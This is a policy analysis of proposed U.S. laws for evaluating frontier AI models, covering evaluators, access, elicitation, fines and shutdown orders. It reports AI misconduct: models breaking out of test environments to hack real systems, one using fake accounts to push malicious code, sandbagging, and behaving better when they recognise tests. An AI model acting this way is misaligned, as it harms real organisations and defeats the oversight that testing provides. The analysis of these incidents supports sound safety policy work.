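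Models can do harm without having any customers. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face were being tested internally. Someone could also steal the weights of an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that developers increasingly use models to build their successors. An unnoticed flaw in one model could therefore affect the next.

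It is hard to define internal use. A model changes constantly during training, and staff have to use it to find out what it can do and make it safer. A law that required clearance before any use would block that work. SB 27 would instead restrict use by purpose. For a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate AI research. This would slow the use of models to build other models. However, customers could have the model before the company's own researchers could use it to automate their work, so the delay would not guarantee an evaluation before release.

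A drafter could instead require an evaluation before a model works on the company's systems with little supervision. Even that requirement would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during an evaluation. Some check of the test environment has to come before the evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the timing of evaluation to the company. A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews its own risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. For very large developers, the licensed verifier can ask for records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, and the Commerce Department could restrict internal use in an emergency. This is more flexible than a fixed checkpoint, but an outsider might not examine a model until the company has used it internally for months. California may go further, since its Government Operations Agency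 recommended in November independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### After release

Developers continue training a model after its release and connect it to new tools, and users find ways around its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act therefore requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which can include adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). The under secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for which changes count.

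Counting later training can also bring a model under the law long after its release. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original model and 4 × 10²⁵ for later updates, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, but the public would have been using the model for months before it passed the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer could avoid this by estimating its updates in advance, and SB 53 already covers developers who intend to exceed the threshold. But plans change, so the law should specify how soon after exceeding it a developer must act.

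### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back or force users to install a fix. Testing before release is therefore more important than for other models, because an evaluation after release can warn people but cannot remove the danger. The AI Risk Evaluation Act expressly includes open-source releases in its ban, and the FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new report.

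Responsibility for modified models is harder to assign. The AI Risk Evaluation Act treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model as a developer. A university laboratory that retrained a large open-weight model would have the same duty to participate in evaluation as the company that built it, even if it used very little compute. The duty should depend on whether the modification could plausibly add a dangerous ability or remove an important safeguard.

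Developers of open-weight models have reason to fear that evaluation will become a ban in practice, because testers can always show that someone could remove the safeguards. Most of the industry opposed limits on such models in a July 2026 open letter organized by Nvidia. According to Masnick in *ai safety*, a collection of Techdirt posts, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. A drafter could reduce this fear by having testers compare an open-weight model with those already available for download. If the model adds little to what people can already do, delaying its release would achieve little.

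### Foreign models

Neither bill exempts foreign developers. The AI Risk Evaluation Act applies to any person who deploys a covered model for use in interstate or foreign commerce. As written, that includes a Chinese company that posts weights online, but the United States would struggle to make that company hand over its training data or to check how much compute it had used.

The compute threshold makes this worse. In the worked example, a foreign developer one year behind could match the American model using 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations under either bill, even if it intended to comply.

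American companies that host foreign models would be easier to regulate than foreign developers, but the AI Risk Evaluation Act defines a developer as someone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model. A cloud company that only offered an unmodified Chinese model would probably not qualify. Congress could require large hosts to notify the government before offering a foreign model above a set capability level. For open-weight models, the government could also download the weights and run the tests itself, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It would not need the developer's cooperation, but it could begin only after the model was public.

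## Choosing the evaluator and carrying out the evaluation

The AI Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department, and a draft bill from Anthropic would let evaluators certify themselves. The choice of evaluator affects how much the testers know and whom they have an incentive to please. Even excellent testers can be much more certain that a model can do something dangerous than that it is safe.

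### A government laboratory or agency

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has scientists with security clearances, supercomputers and long practice in guarding secrets. These would help most in testing for weapons knowledge, because the correct answer to a question about building a nuclear weapon is often classified, and a private tester could not tell whether a model had got it right. The department has less experience with models breaking out of test environments, a problem that caused much of the alarm in 2026. It would have to compete with AI companies for people who understand that problem.

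The AI Risk Evaluation Act gives the department 90 days to set up its testing program and provides no money for it. Ninety days is very little time to hire a team and write classified tests, so the first evaluations would probably rely on tests that the laboratories or developers already had. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Government testers earn nothing extra by passing a model, which is their main advantage over private ones. But they work for an administration that may want American models on the market quickly, or may be in a dispute with a particular developer. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the department, "to the extent feasible", to arrange independent outside assessments and "blind model evaluations". It does not define "blind", which presumably means that testers would not know whose model they were testing.

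The Commerce Department is the other obvious place for a government tester. Its center, CAISI, already has experience with frontier models through voluntary agreements, but it has very little money. FedScoop reports that the House discussion draft of June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. According to Roll Call, the draft would also have let CAISI hire "critical technical experts" at higher pay, but would have ended its authority three years after enactment.

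Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act, which the draft's two lead sponsors introduced in July, does not authorize a comparable sum. It charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

### Private verifiers with a license

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license private verifiers, and each very large developer would have to retain one. The process would work as follows:

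1. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's technical qualifications, and how it will keep up as models change.
2. The under secretary grants a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. The developer retains a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. The verifier can subcontract specialized work but stays responsible for it.
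4. The under secretary can order a further assessment to check the verifier's findings. A verifier loses its license if it departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods.

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that a market of competing verifiers can keep up with the science, while a testing method written into a statute cannot. Keeping up is an advantage because a test can go from very hard to too easy within a year.

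The developer chooses and pays the verifier, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. For the yearly audit of large developers, the FRONTIER Act forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. For verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Congress could extend the same two prohibitions to verifiers.

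Even with those rules, a verifier that wanted to keep a client would have a reason to be lenient. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry as a whole and overseen by the federal government (Claims Journal, 2026). Independent technical experts on its board would review models. A developer could not threaten to take its business elsewhere, although the body would still depend on the industry's money.

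A verifier would also face little legal risk. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except where its own willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity is defensible, since an evaluator with a few dozen employees could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill's immunity is hard to reconcile with Fathom's description of verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", because it leaves loss of the license as the main penalty for careless work.

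The license rules give verifiers a reason to be candid. If a developer turns out to have managed its risks inadequately, its verifier can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers have a year to retain a verifier after the first suitable one is licensed. Even if that license came the day the rules were finished, a developer could wait about 18 months from enactment to retain a verifier, and the first report might come six months after that. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to retain a verifier. This could happen, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the developers or rely on them for access.

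### Evaluators who certify themselves

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October 2026, also requires outside evaluation but has no licensing system. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

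Self-certification would let evaluations begin sooner and prevent a hostile administration from using licenses to shut out evaluators it disliked. Those benefits seem too small to justify giving up any check on quality. A law could, for example, let existing evaluators start work under provisional licenses while the department wrote permanent rules. The draft would also make it hard for the government to block a dangerous model. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of its problems.

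| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Who pays | Security of the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Strong on weapons, weaker on AI | From developers, but not from the administration | Taxpayers; the bill provides no money | Classified facilities, but many companies' secrets in one place |
| Commerce agency such as CAISI | Practice with frontier models, but few resources | From developers, but not from the administration | Taxpayers | Can test in classified settings |
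| Licensed verifier | A condition of the license | A condition of the license, but the developer chooses | Developer | Developer sets reasonable rules |
| Self-certified evaluator | Evaluator vouches for itself | Evaluator vouches for itself | Developer, presumably | No license to lose after a leak |

A law could have government laboratories run the tests that need classified information and licensed verifiers do the continuous work inside companies, which needs more people than an agency is likely to get. The Commerce Department could assign a verifier to each developer, pay the verifier from a common fund financed by developers, and repeat some of its tests.

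### What Illinois and the European Union have enacted

Illinois already requires outside audits under SB 315, though the auditor does not necessarily test the model. This requirement may not last, because the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on outside auditing.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

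The Commission's power to evaluate models has applied since August 2, 2026. The developers' own duty to evaluate models with systemic risk began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission does not have to test every model before release, so it needs far fewer staff, but it has to suspect a problem or receive a warning before it examines a model.

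### Agreeing the risks to test

An evaluation begins with a list of harms to test for. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, an adversary's use of a model as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the system's designers or operators.

The list also includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Testers could measure how well a model does an accountant's work, but whether accountants lose their jobs depends on employers, prices and law. The bill also defines loss of control so broadly that it covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Every current model does that sometimes, so they would all fail a test based on this definition, and the results would not help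 officials decide which one to worry about.

The FRONTIER Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines much as SB 53 does. This narrow scope makes testing easier, but it could leave out serious dangers below the definition's high threshold.

Testers then have to turn each risk into a task. "Cyberattack" is too vague to test, but they can test whether a model that starts with limited access to a company's network can take over the whole network without help. They should also decide beforehand which results would be worrying. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes the result can argue that the task was unrealistic or that the threshold was always meant to be higher.

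### Getting access

The AI Risk Evaluation Act lets the department request whatever it needs from a developer, which may include:

- the model's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights or other adjustable parameters
- its "interface engine or other implementation" (probably the software that runs the model, usually called an inference engine)
- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects

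Different kinds of access support different conclusions:

| Access | What testers can find out |
|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model behaves for customers, with safeguards on |
| A version without safeguards | What it can do for someone who gets past them |
| Weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities; how the model works internally |
| Training data and code | Whether the model has seen the test questions; what behavior its training rewarded |
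| Staff and internal records | What the company already knows; how it uses and monitors the model |

The bill's list does not mention staff. The list is not exhaustive, but the department may request only "materials and information", and a developer could argue that this does not include interviews. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have access to personnel, systems and unredacted records. Access to staff is of little use if they are afraid to talk, which is another reason to protect what they tell the evaluator. The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact with METR, may have made his colleagues less willing to speak openly.

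The AI Risk Evaluation Act has no rules on how the department must store the model weights it receives or when it must delete them, and a government store of every frontier model's weights would be a prime target for foreign spies. The FRONTIER Act instead lets a developer impose security rules on the verifier, provided they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting the developer's secrets. Auditors may have to read documents on the developer's premises and leave without notes or copies.

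Testing on the developer's own computers is usually safer for the weights, but it exposes the test questions to the developer, which could then train its next model to answer them. The government also cannot put classified questions on a company's ordinary servers, so for weapons tests, at least, the weights probably have to go to a classified facility. A law should require a record of everyone who had access to the weights there and set a date for deleting them.

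### Drawing out the model's full ability

Testers next try to find the most the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed if testers give it software tools, let it try repeatedly or train it further on similar tasks. Attackers can spend months doing the same. If testers do elicitation badly, the model looks safer than it is.

Britain's AI Security Institute published a good example of an evaluation, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, on December 1, 2026. The institute tested the two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Many hacking exercises contain a weakness planted for the model to find, but the institute planted none in this network and had its design reviewed for security. It also turned off the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could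 do.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a 75% chance of success in each run would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time.

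The conditions favored the models, however. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute can therefore conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can find and exploit a path through a carefully designed network on its own, but not that it would beat an alert security team or that a member of the public could use the released version this way.

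Time limits can matter just as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so testers who stopped every run after five hours would have recorded 12 failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the newer models' successes, because more time or better tools might have changed the result.

The runs were cheap. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50, and the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. These figures exclude the far larger cost of the staff who designed and built the network. A legislature that funds evaluation should therefore expect to pay mostly for people and new tests, and can afford to require many runs of each test.

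A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers with access to the weights can train the model on the task and see whether its score jumps. This helps but does not rule out sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its own assessment the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

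### Testing the safeguards and containing the test

With the safeguards turned back on, testers try to get past them. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and methods that match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques experts expect in the real world. A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a team that fails after two weeks shows only that the safeguards withstood it for that long. A popular model will have millions of users with much longer to try.

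The safeguards for models that developers use internally are mostly monitoring and containment. METR ran a pilot assessment of these safeguards with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would start operating without permission. Customer access to the models would have been useless for this, because the risk depends on what the agents can reach and who checks their work.

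Testing a model can itself cause harm. In another exercise, the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute has since ended its standard practice of enabling internet access.

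This happened at one of the most capable government evaluators in the world, so a law that leads to many more evaluations should set rules for containing them. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the department would develop containment recommendations from what it learns in testing, which would be too late for the first tests. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act partly because it includes a way of handling containment failures.

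### Models that recognize tests

Models sometimes detect that they are in a test and may behave better because of it. An evaluation of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, then fails to measure its normal behavior. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the incident, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognized the evaluation.

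The reason a model behaved well in testing matters a great deal when deciding whether to release it. Improvements from better training should carry over to real use, but good behavior that depends on recognizing a test might not. Testers can make their tests more realistic, search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, or study records of ordinary use. None of these methods can yet rule out the possibility that a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

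The opposite mistake is also possible. In the four incidents that Anthropic reported, Claude models entered other organizations' systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. An evaluation partner had misconfigured the system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The incidents show that containment failed, but it is harder to tell from them whether the models would have attacked systems they knew to be real.

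Training can make test results misleading even when a model does not recognize that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep some tests secret and to look at what the training rewarded.

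An evaluation can miss rare behavior because it runs too few tests, even if the model isn't deceiving the evaluator. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a thousand test runs have only about a 10% chance of catching it. If people then use the model for a million tasks, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times.

### Judging the result

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how limited a favorable conclusion can be. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far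 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but quite misleading. A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model, so a law that relies on such conclusions should give them an expiry date. The law should also require evaluators to state the reasons for their verdict.

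The review was also "relatively lightweight". METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own. Reviewing a company's argument this way can still be worthwhile. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In November, METR published a second review of the August report, with much more access than it had for the first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the section on AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator and a developer can therefore look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether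 a threshold has been passed. Because the two reviews cover different risks, comparing them does not show what the extra access contributed.

The FRONTIER Act requires an even harder judgment: whether a developer has reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose that a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass only if the chance of catastrophe were below 2%. No test of a model produces a probability like that, so the verifier would have to estimate it from capability tests, judgments about safeguards and guesses about who might misuse the model. Two competent verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

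Cotra worries that plans for outsiders to verify and audit AI safety are getting ahead of the science. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. But tests of hacking ability are now fairly well developed, as Zero Energy shows, while tests of a model's intentions are not. A law could reasonably set pass marks for hacking ability and, for now, require only evidence and reasoned opinions about intentions. The FRONTIER Act would allow this because the under secretary writes the minimum requirements for assessments, but the Act's single standard of benefit against risk would still apply at the end.

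### What evaluators see and what they may report

What an evaluator learns depends largely on the terms of its access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members use the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions.

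Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

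These arrangements go well beyond what outsiders had before. For the October review, METR had no such access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. But the public still could not see some important examples, which Anthropic had left out of its public report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

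Closer access has so far come with more redaction. In METR's spring pilot with four companies, the companies withheld almost nothing from the public that was important to METR's conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, and METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, and METR thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

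Evaluators can also miss evidence because the company has not found it. After the OpenAI breakout in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

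The episode is a good argument for outside evaluation, since preparing for METR's visit exposed a mistake that Anthropic had not noticed. It also shows how much evaluators depend on the company and its models. Six people cannot read 9.2 million transcripts, and if Claude overlooked a kind of misbehavior, they would have little chance of finding it. A statute could require developers to keep complete records of their tests and let evaluators search them with tools they choose.

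The FRONTIER Act would deal with some of these problems. A verifier would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any material limit on what the verifier could see, and officials could ask for the unredacted version and the evidence behind it.

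## What happens after an evaluation: reports, fines and orders to stop

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous without giving anyone the power to keep it off the market. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit to testing but not to pass. The FRONTIER Act sets a standard and lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model in an emergency. Anthropic's draft bill would leave that decision to a federal judge.

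### A duty to be tested, not to pass

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. bill, would let a developer deploy its model whatever the Energy Department's tests find, as long as the developer takes part in the testing program and supplies the requested materials. The bill sets no passing score, and the department would not issue approvals.

Some press coverage described the bill differently. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on deployment until a model meets the bill's "required safety criteria", with fines for every day it operates "without government clearance". That would resemble drug approval, where the regulator can refuse to allow a product on the market.

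*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote a year later. The article links to the text they introduced in 2025, so they do not seem to have added a pass mark. In their letter to congressional leaders, they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", which supports compulsory testing but not necessarily compulsory approval.

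The department might still be able to hold up a release indirectly. It can request whatever it needs for the program, and a developer cannot deploy a model while a request is unanswered. The bill does not limit the number of requests, so an official who wanted to stop a model could keep making them. To contest a request, the developer would have to rely on general administrative law, because the bill includes no procedure for doing so. Anyone who wants the government to be able to refuse a release should write that power into the bill, because the government can use repeated requests to delay a release without giving a reason.

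### What the department would produce

After testing a model, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it evaluated and the safety measures. It would also recommend ways to contain the model and plans for emergencies. The developer would not have to follow any of this advice.

The other main product is a plan for Congress, due within 360 days of enactment. It must summarize the test results and recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. The department would update the plan at least once a year until the program ended after seven years. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, so it could have as little as nine months of results when it wrote the first plan.

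The bill is therefore mostly a way to gather evidence for a later law. That is defensible for risks that testers cannot yet measure well. But if an early test showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the department could warn the developer and tell Congress, and any order to stop would have to be issued under another law.

A bad report might still influence the developer. A company that released a model after reading that it was dangerous would find it harder to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But the testing is classified, so the people harmed might never obtain the report.

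### When a developer falls short under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a standard, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but falling short of it does not automatically stop anything. Suppose a licensed verifier reports on March 1 that a very large developer has not reduced its risks enough. The text before the U.S. Congress sets these deadlines:

1. By March 15, the developer tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
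2. Within seven days of receiving that answer, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
3. By March 31, the developer sends the under secretary of commerce for AI security a summary of the findings, with the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

The bill fines a developer that misses these steps or misrepresents what it has done, but it does not expressly fine one that responds on time, receives a second unfavorable opinion and continues anyway. The rules that the under secretary must write on the "circumstances mandating corrective action" could close this gap. Until those rules exist, a developer with a failing report would mainly face publicity, unless the danger was urgent enough for an emergency order.

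A favorable report can also expire. If a verifier learns something that invalidates an earlier finding, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report. The under secretary can require a new assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident.

### How large the fines are

A developer that violated the AI Risk Evaluation Act would pay at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. If the company had refused to take part in evaluation for all 92 days of that quarter, the minimum fine would have been $92 million, or about 0.5% of its revenue.

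The minimum fine alone would therefore not deter a company of that size, but defying the law could still be expensive. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more. A developer that refused testing and also released its model would break two rules and might owe the minimum for each. Paying would not make the release legal, and few companies with investors and government customers would want to break a federal law openly every day. The comparison also uses revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter.

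The deployment ban may be weaker than it looks. The Senate bill provides a fine for breaking it but does not expressly let the government ask a court for an injunction. The FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General seek one, and a similar sentence would fit easily into the Senate bill.

The same $92 million would crush a university laboratory that counted as a developer because it had modified a large open-weight model. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by tying its maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models to their size, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $17 billion a quarter, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

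The federal bills differ greatly in what a quarter of defiance could cost the same company. The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, come from Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026):

| Violation | Fine per day | Over 92 days | Share of $17 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act: refusing to take part | At least $1 million | At least $92 million | 0.5% or more |
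| FRONTIER Act: breaking a reporting or assessment duty | Up to $1 million | Up to $92 million | Up to 0.5% |
| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million | Up to $920 million | Up to 5.4% |
| AI Kill Switch Act: having no way to shut a model down | Up to $2 million | Up to $184 million | Up to 1.1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act: defying a shutdown order | Up to $20 million | Up to $1.84 billion | Up to 10.8% |

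In the first two rows, $1 million a day is the minimum fine for a developer under the Senate bill and the maximum for one violation under the House bill. The FRONTIER Act also punishes willful defiance of an emergency order with up to ten years in prison, which an executive may fear more than a fine the company can afford.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the whole model or only part of its use, such as access by certain customers or use without a particular safeguard. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Suppose the Secretary acts on June 1:

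1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
2. The developer has until June 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
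3. The provisional order lapses on July 16, after 45 days, if not sooner. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the facts behind it.
4. A final order issued on July 16 would last until October 14. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that point.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

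The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. So a risk may count as imminent if it exists now, even if no disaster is about to happen.

The Secretary's burden of proof, "adequate evidence", is also fairly light. The bill does not define the term, but in federal contracting rules it means enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary chooses the hearing officer. The court would then ask whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

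Courts could not review a provisional order before a final order, except on constitutional claims. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a judge reviewed the order. If an order stopped all of Anthropic's models for 45 days, the company would lose about $8.3 billion in revenue, at $185 million a day. That is enough to justify letting a judge examine the evidence sooner, even though one order would probably cover only one or two models and a company's lost revenue is not comparable to deaths.

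### The kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, days after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware, it would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

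A House bill to require kill switches for frontier AI would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The trigger would be an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

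These amounts are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which match SB 53's, but the harm must already have happened unless the developer has lost control of the model. The bill would therefore help more after an incident than after a worrying test result. It might not cover an internal test like OpenAI's, since Tom's Hardware describes shutdown orders as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

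Roll Call's account of the bill does not include a standard of proof or a route of appeal. A developer could normally challenge a shutdown order under general administrative law, but the lawsuit might take months.

A shutdown mechanism also could not reach stolen weights or downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Anthropic's draft

*What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026 that it was circulating its draft bill to lawmakers, and that a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack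 or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and prove its case. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The developer would therefore not have to stop anything until a judge had ruled, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to stop first.

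| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, on the Commerce Department's petition |
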